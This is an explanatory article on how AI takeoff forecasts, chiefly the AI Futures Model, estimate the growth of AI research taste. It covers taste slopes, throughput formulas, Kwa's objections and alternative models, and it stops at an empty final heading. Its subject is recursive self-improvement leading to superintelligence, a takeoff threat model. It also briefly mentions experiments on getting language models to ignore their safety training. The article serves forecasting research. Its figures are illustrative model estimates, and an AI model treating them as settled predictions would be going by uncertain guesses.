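# How AI takeoff forecasts model the growth of research taste, and whether taste must be learned from experience

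## What is research taste, and why does a takeoff forecast need a number for it?

An AI takeoff forecast estimates how fast AI capability would grow once AI systems do the research that leads to better AI. Growth could be unusually fast because better AI speeds up research, and faster research leads to better AI sooner. But discoveries also get harder to make as the easy ones run out, which slows research down. Whether progress accelerates or peters out depends on which effect is stronger.

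A timelines forecast gives a date for a milestone, which does not require estimating how good AI systems will become at choosing research. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, puts the automation of more than 99% of AI research and development in late 2032 without relying on superhuman judgement about experiments. A takeoff forecast starts at roughly that point, and it is hard to make one without estimating how good that judgement will become.

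The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, measures takeoff as the time between milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that can do all of an AI project's coding work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes this milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all AI research and development, with the research taste of the project's best human. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

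In *AI 2027*, getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, was less sure in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety research podcast. His median was two years, and he gave about a 20% chance that it would take ten years or more. He also said that if a very fast takeoff happens, he would expect it to come mostly from research taste.

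Research taste is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Researchers use the term to compliment one another, without attaching a number to it. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a research update on a test for language models, divides it into a strategic part, choosing a problem, and a tactical part, choosing how to attack it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* discusses how companies with few chips might out-think companies with many. It credits the Chinese developer DeepSeek with great research taste for inventing a way to shrink the memory a model uses while generating text and a more efficient form of reinforcement learning.

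In their models, takeoff forecasters define research taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment, relative to the median researcher at an AI company. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and someone with a taste of 3 gets three times as much value from each experiment. A single number is convenient, but it covers several skills that may not improve together. An AI might be good at judging which of two training runs will work better and still have no idea which line of research is worth pursuing over the next year.

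### Why experiments are scarce

In many fields, researchers can discard most bad ideas by thinking about them, but this is harder in AI research. According to *When Decades Become Days*, an essay prompted by *AI 2027*, AI researchers have plenty of ideas for training better models but can't tell in advance which are good, and practitioners have compared the process to alchemy. To find out whether an idea works, researchers have to train a model with the proposed change and see whether it beats a model without it. An engineer has to implement the idea, the training run occupies chips for hours or weeks, and someone has to evaluate the result.

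One run is seldom enough to judge an idea, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Researchers have to test promising ideas again at larger sizes, and each step up takes more computation. Epoch AI says experiments take so much computing power partly because researchers need to test whether algorithms scale.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs, the runs that produce a released model, made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. All three companies therefore spent several times as much on other research computing as on final runs. Not all of that paid for experiments, since the companies also generated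 synthetic training data and trained models that they never released. Spending also doesn't translate directly into computation, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

Now suppose that AI systems take over the coding. Implementation, which used to take an engineer days, takes minutes, and the queue of experiments ready to run grows very long. The chips are the same chips as before. Lifland asks his listeners to imagine a project that can code anything instantly while its taste and its computing power stay fixed. He expects such a project to gain a good deal and then to stall, because fast coding does not help anyone choose among the experiments in the queue. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, names the same obstacle. With a fixed amount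 of computing power, only so many experiments can run in parallel. (A software intelligence explosion is a takeoff that feeds on better software alone, with no additional chips.)

Automated coders can get more out of limited chips by making fewer of the mistakes that ruin a run, stopping hopeless runs early, and getting an answer from a smaller model where a person would have used a larger one. Forethought adds that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, and thinks such workarounds might be enough to allow an intelligence explosion anyway. More chips would help too, but chip production and data centres have long lead times, so in a takeoff of a few months a project would have to rely largely on what it already owns. A project with ideas for a million experiments and enough chips to run a thousand would still have to choose among them, and its progress would depend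 heavily on which thousand it ran.

### From taste to capability

To connect taste to capability, the forecasts use research effort, which is research taste multiplied by experiment throughput. Lifland suggests thinking of research effort as a count of experiments adjusted for quality. Throughput is the number of experiments a project completes in a given time, and it depends on both the project's coding labour and its computing power for experiments.

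A team that runs 100 experiments a month with a taste of 1 has a research effort of 100. If a second team runs only 50 a month but has a taste of 3, its research effort is 150, which is 50% more from half as many experiments.

Suppose next that the first team acquires an AI that can implement 1,000 experiments a month, but its chips can run only 120. Its research effort rises from 100 to 120, and it is still behind. If its taste then doubles, from 1 to 2, its research effort becomes 240 on the same chips. Taste in this sense multiplies computing power, which is why Lifland, who grants that taste must have a limit somewhere, expects coding to reach its limit much earlier. The hard ceiling of 120 is a simplification, since forecasters assume that coding labour can partly make up for missing chips, with diminishing benefit as the imbalance grows.

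Research raises a project's software efficiency, which is how much capability the project gets from a given amount of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), relative to a base year. If a project can match a base-year model with a tenth of the training compute, its software efficiency is 10. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If the same project also trains its next model with three times the base-year compute, its effective compute is 30 times the base-year figure, and forecasters treat the model as equivalent to one trained with base-year methods on 30 times the compute.

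The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, the forecast that gives taste its most explicit role, uses effective compute to measure capability. This measure is less solid than it looks, because judging whether two training methods reach the same capability requires some other measure, such as a set of tests, and a different set can give a different software efficiency. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge this, and they increasingly doubt that a single quantity of training compute determines capability.

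Uplift is the factor by which AI systems speed up AI software research compared with humans working alone from the same state of knowledge. An uplift of 10 means that research goes ten times as fast as it would with unaided humans. It does not mean that progress is ten times as fast as it was some years before, when there were easier discoveries to make. Lifland gives the extreme example of an AI with an uplift of a million. It would have an enormous effect today, but it would make very little progress if algorithms were already close to their limits, because there would be almost nothing left to find.

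*When Decades Become Days* illustrates how much of a large speed-up could come from taste. By the end of *AI 2027*, AI research runs 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI assistance. The essay reaches that figure by supposing that AI systems choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and need 25 times less computing power per experiment. The first two improvements are matters of taste and together contribute a factor of 50, without which the speed-up would fall from 2,500 to 50. The other two raise throughput and contribute the remaining factor of 50. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and the division between taste and throughput is not sharp, because deciding that a small experiment will be enough also takes judgement.

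So a forecaster needs to estimate how good an AI's taste is when AI takes over the research, and how fast it improves afterwards. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be* breaks a takeoff down into the initial speed-up, whether progress then accelerates or slows down, and the distance to the limits of AI software. The starting level of taste affects the initial speed-up, while its rate of improvement affects what happens next. The rate matters more for whether an explosion is possible, because research problems keep getting harder. Excellent but fixed taste would speed up research at first, but taste has to keep improving to offset the growing difficulty.

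### Three ways for an AI's taste to improve

The most familiar way to improve an AI's research taste is to train a more capable model. When developers use more compute or better algorithms, the new model tends to be better at many things at once, and judgement about experiments may well be one of them. On this view, taste rises with general capability, as skill at mathematics and translation has, so it needs no special treatment.

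An existing model can also deliberate for longer before it chooses an experiment. It might draft fifty experiments instead of one, criticise each, combine the best features of several and run only the one it judges best. This takes computing power but no new training. The model's judgement limits how much this helps. If it has a mistaken idea of what makes an experiment promising, it will misjudge all fifty drafts in the same way.

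Finally, an AI can learn from the outcomes of experiments it has run or read about. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) describes data that could be used for such learning. The researchers took pairs of competing ideas for the same goal, such as two methods of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and tested both on several benchmarks. The idea that won more often became the correct answer, which could only be found by running the experiments. On unpublished projects, whose results it could not have read, their system picked the winner 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

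In practice these ways overlap, especially training and experience. Developers train language models on text that includes papers and textbooks full of reported experiments, so a new model has in effect read about many outcomes. If it has better taste than its predecessor, it could be more capable in general or have absorbed more results, and we can't tell which from the improvement alone.

Forecasters mostly assume that taste improves as models become more capable. Lifland calls the rate of this improvement the most important parameter for whether a fast takeoff is possible, and the AI Futures Model ties an AI's taste to its effective compute. Under that assumption, AI progress can feed itself on the same chips, because better taste raises software efficiency, higher efficiency makes the next model more capable, and a more capable model has better taste. Oliver Sourbut objects in *Research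 is exploration* that taste comes from looking at the world.

The central question is whether an AI's research taste can improve as fast as its general capability, or only as fast as experimental results come in. If taste depends on results, its growth is limited by how many experiments can be run, and so by the same shortage of chips that makes taste valuable. A more capable model might learn more from each result, which would loosen the limit somewhat, but it would still have to wait for the results.

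## How does the AI Futures Model make AI research taste improve?

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, uses one set of equations for both timelines and takeoff, across all three stages. AIs first take over coding, then take over the choice of experiments, and finally improve themselves with no human researchers involved. The length of the middle stage, from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, depends mainly on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AIs' research taste is at the start, and how quickly it improves.

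The AI Futures Model simulates a feedback loop. The best AI's capability determines its research taste. That taste and the taste of the remaining human researchers together determine the project's taste. The project's research effort (taste times throughput) then raises software efficiency, which makes the best AI more capable.

### The human scale

The developers assume that taste follows a lognormal distribution among researchers, which means that the logarithm of taste follows the familiar bell curve. They set the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best in a thousand, at 3.7, a figure that rests mostly on surveys. The best in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so if z is the number of standard deviations,

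taste = 3.7^(z/3.1).

Each additional standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.53. A researcher two standard deviations above the median has a taste of 2.3, and a researcher one standard deviation below it has a taste of 0.66.

### From capability to taste

An AI has a position on the same scale. The developers assume that this position rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, so each doubling of effective compute moves the AI up by the same number of standard deviations. They then convert standard deviations into taste with the human formula. A straight line in the logarithm of effective compute, once exponentiated, becomes a power of effective compute:

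T = T₀ × (E/E₀)^m

Here T is the AI's taste and E is its effective compute. T₀ and E₀ are an Automated Coder's taste and effective compute, which anchor the curve. The exponent m is the taste slope, the number of times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles.

The median taste slope appears to be 0.248. The developers calculate that, in the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of uplift would take about 20% longer than the one before, a factor of 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1). This formula fits the rest of the model if 0.248 is the taste slope and 0.315 is the exponent for diminishing returns. At that slope, doubling effective compute raises taste by 19%, and multiplying it by ten raises taste by 77%. An AI needs about 16 times as much effective compute to double its taste.

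Suppose an AI has the taste of a median researcher and the project wants one with the taste of its best researcher. Taste has to rise by a factor of 3.7, so effective compute has to rise by a factor of 3.7^(1/0.248), which is about 195, or 7.6 doublings. The developers estimate that effective compute rose by roughly a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which were released 29 months apart. Going from median to top taste takes a little over half as many doublings. The full increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would multiply an AI's taste by almost ten.

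The model applies the same formula far beyond the human range. The AI Futures Project defines a Superintelligent AI Researcher as an AI whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median researcher. The developers measure these gaps in standard deviations, which puts such an AI 9.3 standard deviations above the median. The table uses the median slope and leaves out the ceiling on taste, which would lower the values at the top.

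| Level | Standard deviations above the median | Taste | Effective compute, relative to an AI with median taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best researcher in a thousand | 3.1 | 3.7 | 195 |
| Twice as far above the median | 6.2 | 14 | 38,000 |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | 9.3 | 51 | 7.5 million |

The taste slope combines two separate estimates. The first is how fast AIs climb the scale of human research taste, which the developers infer from how fast AIs passed through the human range at other tasks. At the median settings, an AI climbs about 0.41 standard deviations per doubling of effective compute. The second is how much better taste gets with each standard deviation, which comes from the estimate that the best researcher in a thousand is 3.7 times as good as the median researcher. If that ratio were 10 and AIs climbed the scale at the same speed, the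 slope would be 0.44 instead of 0.248. So a judgement about how much human researchers differ affects how fast AI taste grows, even long after AIs have passed every human.

The AI Futures Model uses different values for the slope across many runs. It links the values so that in runs where AIs improve quickly at coding, they also tend to improve quickly at research taste.

The anchor is at least as uncertain as the slope. In the December model, the developers extrapolated METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that an AI can complete, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They then had to guess how good such an AI would be at choosing experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, was uneasy about this step. He thought that matching a level of taste to a particular time horizon was less reasonable than guessing that taste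 starts to improve significantly once AI agents speed up coding by a factor of ten or a hundred. When he checked the model with his own settings, the AIs had the taste of a median researcher at about the point where they sped up coding tenfold, which sounded right to him. This only shows that two of his guesses are compatible, since he had no measurement of AI taste to check either against.

### From the AI's taste to the project's taste

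Most projects will have human researchers and AIs working together for a while, so the model combines their taste. It assumes that AIs replace every researcher whose taste is lower than theirs, and it sets the project's taste to the mean taste of all the humans and AIs then choosing experiments.

Suppose a project has five researchers whose tastes are 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.4 and 2.2, for a mean of 1.2. An AI with a taste of 0.7 replaces only the weakest researcher, and the mean rises to 1.22. An AI with a taste of 1.5 replaces four of the five, and the mean rises to 1.64. Once the AI's taste reaches 3, it replaces everyone, and the project's taste equals the AI's.

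The full lognormal distribution gives the same pattern. Mean human taste is about 1.09, slightly above the median because a few researchers are much better than the rest. An AI with median taste replaces half the researchers but raises the mean only to about 1.23, a gain of 12%. When the AI's taste reaches 2, the project's taste is barely higher than the AI's own, because few humans have better taste than the AI. Improvements in AI taste therefore have little effect on research at first and almost their full effect later, even if the AI's taste grows at a steady rate.

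### Throughput and software efficiency

The model calculates experiment throughput (X) from computing power for experiments (C) and coding labour (L):

X = [α(C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Economists use functions of this form for two inputs that can partly replace each other. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 give each input diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundred times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much, because coders working in parallel get in each other's way. The weight α sets the relative importance of computing power, and ρ sets how easily one input makes up for the other. The median value of ρ is −0.155, which makes the inputs slight complements, so more of one is worth less when the other is scarce.

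Suppose both inputs start at 1 and α is 0.66. A hundred times as much coding labour would then about double throughput, while ten times as much computing power would multiply it by 2.6. Unlimited coding labour would multiply throughput by about 15, and only more computing power could raise it further. The value of α here is chosen to match Lifland's recollection, on AXRP, that the model allows an uplift of something like 15 from unlimited coding. The developers are very unsure of this limit, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201.

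Taste multiplies throughput directly, so doubling a project's taste doubles its research effort. In this example, the project would need a hundred times as many coders to get the same increase.

The coding labour in the formula includes AIs as well as humans. The developers split coding into many tasks and assume that extra work on one task does little to make up for missing work on another, so total coding labour stays low while some tasks still need humans. They also give fixed shares of the project's chips to training, experiments and running automated coders, so a simulated project can't move chips from experiments to training a larger model, or the reverse.

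Software efficiency then grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort.

The law comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it to describe economies in which ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, which equals research effort times S^(−β). If β were zero, constant research effort would produce constant percentage growth. With β at 0.315, the same effort produces less than half the percentage growth once software efficiency has risen tenfold. METR's simpler forecast uses the same law, but its research effort depends only on labour and computing power.

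Lifland explained the law on AXRP in terms of a research stock, the sum of all research effort so far. Raising software efficiency by one order of magnitude requires increasing the stock by β orders of magnitude. With β at 0.315, a tenfold increase in efficiency takes about 2.1 times the stock.

### Once round the loop

Suppose that AIs with median taste do all of a project's research and that its chips never change. The project's research stock so far is equivalent to 1,000 experiments chosen with a taste of 1. How many more experiments does the project need before its AIs match the best human's taste?

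Effective compute has to rise by a factor of 195, and because training compute is fixed, the whole increase has to come from software. The research stock must therefore reach about 5.3 times its starting level (195^0.315). If the AIs' taste stayed at 1, the project would need about 4,300 more experiments. But their taste improves along the way, so each experiment adds more to the stock than the one before, and the project needs only about 2,000.

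At 1,000 experiments a year, the improvement in taste saves the project more than two years. If only taste improves, progress speeds up when m is greater than β and slows down when m is smaller.

### What the equations leave out

After running 2,000 experiments, the AIs in this example had 3.7 times the taste they started with. In the model's equations, taste depends on effective compute, and experiments affect taste only by making software more efficient. The equations have no term for how many experiments the AIs have run or what they learned from them.

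Suppose a project triples its training compute and runs no experiments. Its effective compute triples, so the taste of its next AI rises by 31%. Or suppose one company spends years developing a set of algorithms, and another obtains a copy of them without the first company's record of thousands of failed and successful experiments. If the two companies have the same training compute, their AIs have the same taste.

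Substituting the model's equation for software efficiency into its equation for taste shows that taste rises with the research stock as well as with training compute. At the median settings, doubling the stock raises taste by about 73%. But the stock measures how much experiments advanced the software, not how many results the AI had to learn from, so it doesn't measure experience. An experiment chosen with a taste of 3 adds three times as much to the stock as one chosen with a taste of 1, although the AI sees a single result either way. The stock can therefore grow faster and faster while the project completes the same number of experiments each month.

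The AI Futures Model has no variable for an experience stock (the accumulated results from which a researcher's taste comes) or for sample efficiency (how much a learner improves from each result). A model built on experience would need both. Human taste doesn't respond to experience either, because the model keeps its lognormal distribution fixed. When AI coders let human researchers test ten times as many ideas, those researchers get more done, but their judgement doesn't improve any faster.

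Leaving experience out of the formula could be harmless if experience and effective compute grow together. They plausibly have so far, since companies with better algorithms and more chips have also run more experiments. A formula based on effective compute alone could then predict taste quite well without describing where it comes from. But experience and effective compute might stop growing together in a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, because effective compute could rise a hundredfold while the rate of experiments hardly changed.

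In the AI Futures Project's account of the model, Lifland acknowledges a related gap in the model, which implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. He guesses that modelling data explicitly would lengthen his timelines a bit, especially if AI-generated data turns out to be a poor substitute for real data, and he adjusted his forecast of when coding will be automated to reflect this. Experimental results are also data, and the assumption matters more after coding is automated, when AIs choose the experiments.

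### Kwa's objections and the ceiling on taste

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discussed the model with Lifland and a colleague for about an hour, then wrote out its equations and listed his doubts. He wondered whether taste keeps growing exponentially with each standard deviation above the median. If it does, and a researcher three standard deviations above the median is 3.7 times as good as the median, then one nine above is about 50 times as good. Kwa had no idea whether a researcher at that level could find research ideas 50 times better.

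In a normal distribution, about one person in ten quintillion is nine standard deviations above the median, so there has never been anyone to compare with. The number 50 comes entirely from extending a curve fitted to people between the median and the best in a thousand. This extrapolation matters because the model puts the Superintelligent AI Researcher at roughly nine standard deviations.

The developers replied that the model has a ceiling on taste, which Kwa's summary had left out. As an AI's taste approaches the ceiling, each further standard deviation adds less than the exponential formula implies, so in practice taste grows more slowly than the power law predicts. They still consider the exponential a good approximation around the human range. They cited a small survey in which each standard deviation between a very good researcher and the best one added about as much as each standard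 deviation between the median researcher and a very good one.

The survey supports the formula within the range of human taste. Beyond that range, the result depends on where the ceiling on taste is, which is also unknown. With a ceiling of 10, AIs would get little further benefit soon after overtaking the best humans, whereas a ceiling of 1,000 would hardly affect growth up to 50. The developers report that limits slow progress somewhat but usually make little difference to how long it takes to reach superintelligence. That result depends on the ceilings they chose, and it isn't evidence that those ceilings are right.

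Kwa also doubted that a mean is the right way to combine the taste of different researchers. Under a mean, the best three researchers in a company of 1,000 would contribute about 1% of the total taste, and replacing them with median researchers would lower the company's taste by less than 1%. But the best researchers often set the direction for everyone else, and Kwa thought they probably contribute more than their share of the mean.

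The developers largely agreed. They had planned to replace the mean with some other aggregate but ran out of time. They expected a more faithful version to be complicated, because it would have to track how much computing power each human and each AI controls. They added that the model ignores ways human and AI taste might complement each other. For example, an AI might notice a promising experiment that a person would have missed, and the person might reject a bad one that the AI liked.

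The choice of aggregate matters most during the handover from humans to AIs. The model uses a mean, so a company's taste rises from 1.09 to 3.7 when AIs match its best researcher, which more than triples its research effort. If its best people already steered most experiments, so that its taste was effectively 3 to begin with, the same AIs would raise research effort by only 23%. Kwa's point could therefore make the forecast speed-up from automating taste much smaller at this stage. It wouldn't change the mechanism of the later explosion, because once AIs have replaced everyone, the project's taste is the AIs' taste under either rule, and its growth still depends on the taste slope.

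Kwa's remaining doubts were about the line between taste and throughput. The developers based their throughput estimates on questions about human researchers, such as how much they would gain from ten times as much computing power or from unlimited coding labour. But a superhuman AI researcher might run each experiment with less computing power, or coordinate many copies of itself better than a company coordinates its staff. The developers accepted that AIs should ideally have different penalties for working in parallel. Kwa wasn't sure whether such gains would differ in practice from an increase in taste, and he suggested that coding and taste might be two ends of a continuous range, from small tasks to large ones. If so, AIs that are learning to handle longer coding tasks are already progressing towards research taste, and the model separates its stages too sharply.

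### Changes since December 2025

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the dates only slightly. It made larger changes to the model, adding methods based on uplift and on revenue to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The December version relied on time horizons for this estimate.

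Both revisions are mainly about when AIs will automate coding, and neither presents a new rule for taste as a main change. The August revision can still affect taste through the anchor. If the new methods halved the effective compute required for an Automated Coder, and the developers didn't change the Automated Coder's assumed taste, an AI with any given effective compute would have 19% more taste than before. This would shift the whole curve without changing its slope.

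In his AXRP interview, released in August, Lifland describes the same framework as the December model, with a taste slope, an exponent for diminishing returns and a limit to taste. He seems to have recorded it before the April revision, because he still gave 2032 as his median for the Automated Coder, so it can't show what changed afterwards. The values of 3.7 and 0.248 date from December 2025, and the developers may have adjusted them since.

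## How do other forecasts treat taste, or do without it?

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast behind *AI 2027*, had no formula for taste. It estimated how long human researchers would need for each step towards superintelligence without AI help or additional chips, then divided that time by an assumed uplift. The first milestone, a superhuman coder, is the older counterpart of the Automated Coder.

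| Milestone | Uplift | Human-only time to the next milestone | Forecast time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The times are medians, and the 4-year figure leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already matches the best human researcher. Uplift rises during each step from one row's value to the next. Four years of human work take about ten months at an uplift of 5 and two months at 25. The simulated median is a little under four months.

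The uplift of 5 involves no improvement in taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked what fast, cheap coders could do for experiments that people had chosen. Such coders would waste fewer runs and let the company give all its chips to its best project for a while. For the uplift of 25, they also imagined 30 times as many researchers, each working 30 times as fast and as competent as the best. The gain in competence contributes a factor of 2.5, which covers engineering as well as taste. They also tried listing each speed-up separately and multiplying, which gave 417, but set this figure aside because it felt too high.

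Beyond the best human, most of the additional uplift comes from taste. A small survey suggested that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the taste of its best one rather than its median one. A Superintelligent AI Researcher is two such gaps above the best human, so Kokotajlo and Lifland squared 3.25, rounded to 10, and multiplied the uplift of 25 at the best human's level by that to get 250. They extrapolated similarly, with a discount, to reach 2,000. The last 114 years of human-only work take roughly six months in the forecast, but would take about four and a half years if uplift stayed at 25.

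Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AIs improve because research accumulates, with each doubling of the total multiplying the value of an AI's labour by a fixed amount. They suppose that it takes 10 years' worth of research to reach an AI as good as a median researcher, and another 5 to reach the Superhuman AI Researcher, so the total rises by a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so the total has to rise by a factor of 1.5², from 15 to about 34, which takes another 19 years' worth of research. If the first gap took 10 years' worth instead of 5, the second would take 60.

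This total measures effort and doesn't include the results an AI has seen. Experience does appear in the reasoning behind the first 4 years. To turn a superhuman coder into a researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine training it to predict the results of experiments before they are run, or to identify the most promising breakthroughs made since its training data ended. Both are ways of learning taste from outcomes, and they worry that correct answers would be hard to obtain. They also give a 30% chance that closing the gap is a scientific problem, for example because research requires better sample efficiency than engineering. The need for experience could therefore delay the AI that matches the best human, but it isn't part of the calculation of the 19 years or the 95.

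Elsewhere, the forecast describes taste as basically how fast a researcher learns from experiments, which is close to sample efficiency. A researcher could have excellent taste in this sense after seeing very few results, but would still need to see some before choosing well.

### Taste as the number of experiments considered

In early 2024, Lifland coded a prototype that simulates experiments one at a time. He and Kokotajlo thought the approach had some promise but never found time to explore it in detail. *Pseudocode for the model* gives the rules.

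The simulation starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. For each one, it draws the design, programming, running and analysis times and the expected gain in algorithmic efficiency from lognormal distributions. Ten research teams then work through the pool. When a team is free, it draws T experiments at random, where T is its taste, and runs the one with the highest expected gain per week of staff time. Each finished experiment raises effective compute, which speeds up every stage of later experiments except running them.

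A team with a taste of 1 runs whatever it draws. How much better a team with a taste of 2 or 4 does depends on how the value of experiments varies. Suppose that all experiments take equally long and that their values follow an exponential distribution, in which high values are steadily rarer than low ones. The better of two draws is then worth 1.5 times the average experiment, and the best of four is worth 2.08 times the average. In general, the expected best of T draws is

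1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T

times the mean. The second draw adds half an average experiment, while the sixteenth adds only a sixteenth of one.

The table compares the exponential distribution with two heavier-tailed distributions, in which extremely valuable experiments are more common. In the lognormal column, the logarithm of value has a standard deviation of 1, chosen here for illustration. The Pareto distribution, which economists often use to model large fortunes, has an even heavier tail. All values are multiples of the mean.

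| Experiments drawn (T) | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.52 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 2.21 | 1.83 |
| 16 | 3.38 | 4.17 | 3.57 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | about 30 | about 89 |

Heavier tails increase the value of taste when T is large, but not always when T is small. Much of the average of a Pareto distribution comes from a few enormous values, and a team that draws only two or four experiments will usually miss them.

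If a team draws 10,000 experiments, as many as the whole pool contains, and their values are exponentially distributed, even its first choice is only about ten times as good as a random one. At the AI Futures Model's median settings, a Superintelligent AI Researcher gets 51 times as much value per experiment as a median researcher. If the median researcher chose at random, a researcher with perfect judgement could not reach 51 times with the exponential or lognormal pool, but could with the Pareto pool. The ceiling on taste therefore depends partly on how the values of the available experiments are distributed.

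The prototype's teams also have perfect judgement about the ideas they draw, and taste determines how many they consider. The selection rule ignores running time, the part of an experiment that occupies the chips, because adding it to the staff time didn't work well.

In the prototype, better AI speeds up design, programming and analysis, but taste (T) stays at the value the modeller gave it. Varying T is listed as future work. Analysing more experiments doesn't make a team's choice of candidates any less random. But because the prototype simulates individual experiments, it would be easy to let T rise with the number a team has completed, which would be a crude model of taste that comes from experience.

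### Better researchers as more researchers

In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden express improvements in the quality of AI researchers as equivalent increases in their number. For example, if making every researcher one standard deviation better helps as much as tripling their number, then making them six standard deviations better helps as much as having 729 times as many (3⁶). If each tripling makes progress 1.5 times as fast, progress would then be about 11 times as fast (1.5⁶).

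Taken literally, this is implausible, because extra workers eventually run out of useful work. The model assumes they keep helping without limit, but most of the extra workers stand for better workers, so the two unrealistic assumptions may roughly cancel out. The conversion works if each additional standard deviation speeds up research by the same factor, even far beyond the human range. Kwa doubted the same assumption in the AI Futures Model.

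At the median settings of Davidson and Houlden's model, a tenfold increase in effective compute improves researchers enough to make research about 4 times as fast. A separate calculation, based partly on the *AI 2027* survey, gives a speedup of 2.2 times, and the AI Futures Model's median taste slope gives 1.77 times. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first two aren't limited to taste, but they differ enough to produce very different takeoffs.

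One objection is that some discoveries may be beyond any number of ordinary researchers. Someone who had read and understood the entire internet would approach research from a new direction, and might easily solve many problems that had defeated everyone else. Past data on how quickly discoveries get harder would then be a poor guide to that person's progress. But this person's advantage comes from how much they have absorbed, so the example supports the importance of experience at least as much as that of intelligence. Davidson and Houlden's conversion depends on how capable an AI is, and has no separate term for what it has learned from experiments.

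Whether progress accelerates in such a model depends on r, the number of times AI capability doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. If r is above 1, each doubling of capability comes faster than the last. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson's best guess for r fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 in later work, while their own assumptions imply about 4. Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old systems, then doubles the result to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this allowance is too small, and point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and never play as well as the best chess engines.

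Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also convert quality into quantity, but they concentrate on what companies could measure. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without more people or chips if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the long-run return to research effort, in software efficiency;
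- the elasticity of research effort to AI capability;
- the elasticity of AI capability to software efficiency.

They estimate the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, measuring capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The second must therefore be greater than about 0.15, which means a model one point higher on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

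Research taste would affect the second number, for which they have almost no evidence. As a rough check, they compare the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey with the index's 16-point rise since early 2025. This gives 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and they think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They also expect the return per point to be rising. The 9% combines coding, taste and everything else that AI does for engineers, so it doesn't measure the effect of better taste alone.

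They suggest another way to estimate the same number. They multiply the quantity of AI researchers by capability raised to a power γ, estimated from older data at between 0.15 and 0.3. The elasticity of research effort is then γ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. For the elasticity to reach 0.15, that share would have to be at least half, even if γ is 0.3. There is no public data on the share.

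Some evidence suggests that quantity is a poor substitute for quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found easy improvements quickly, but once they had used these up, their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Their returns fell much faster than the returns to human labour. The test covered only one optimisation problem, and a better model might level off later.

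In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model, and describe their calibration as very loose. The paper includes data as an input to capability and lets it accumulate as the economy grows, but has no separate stock of experimental results from which an AI could learn taste. Cunningham and colleagues leave the modelling of taste to future work.

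### Choosing experiments as one task among many

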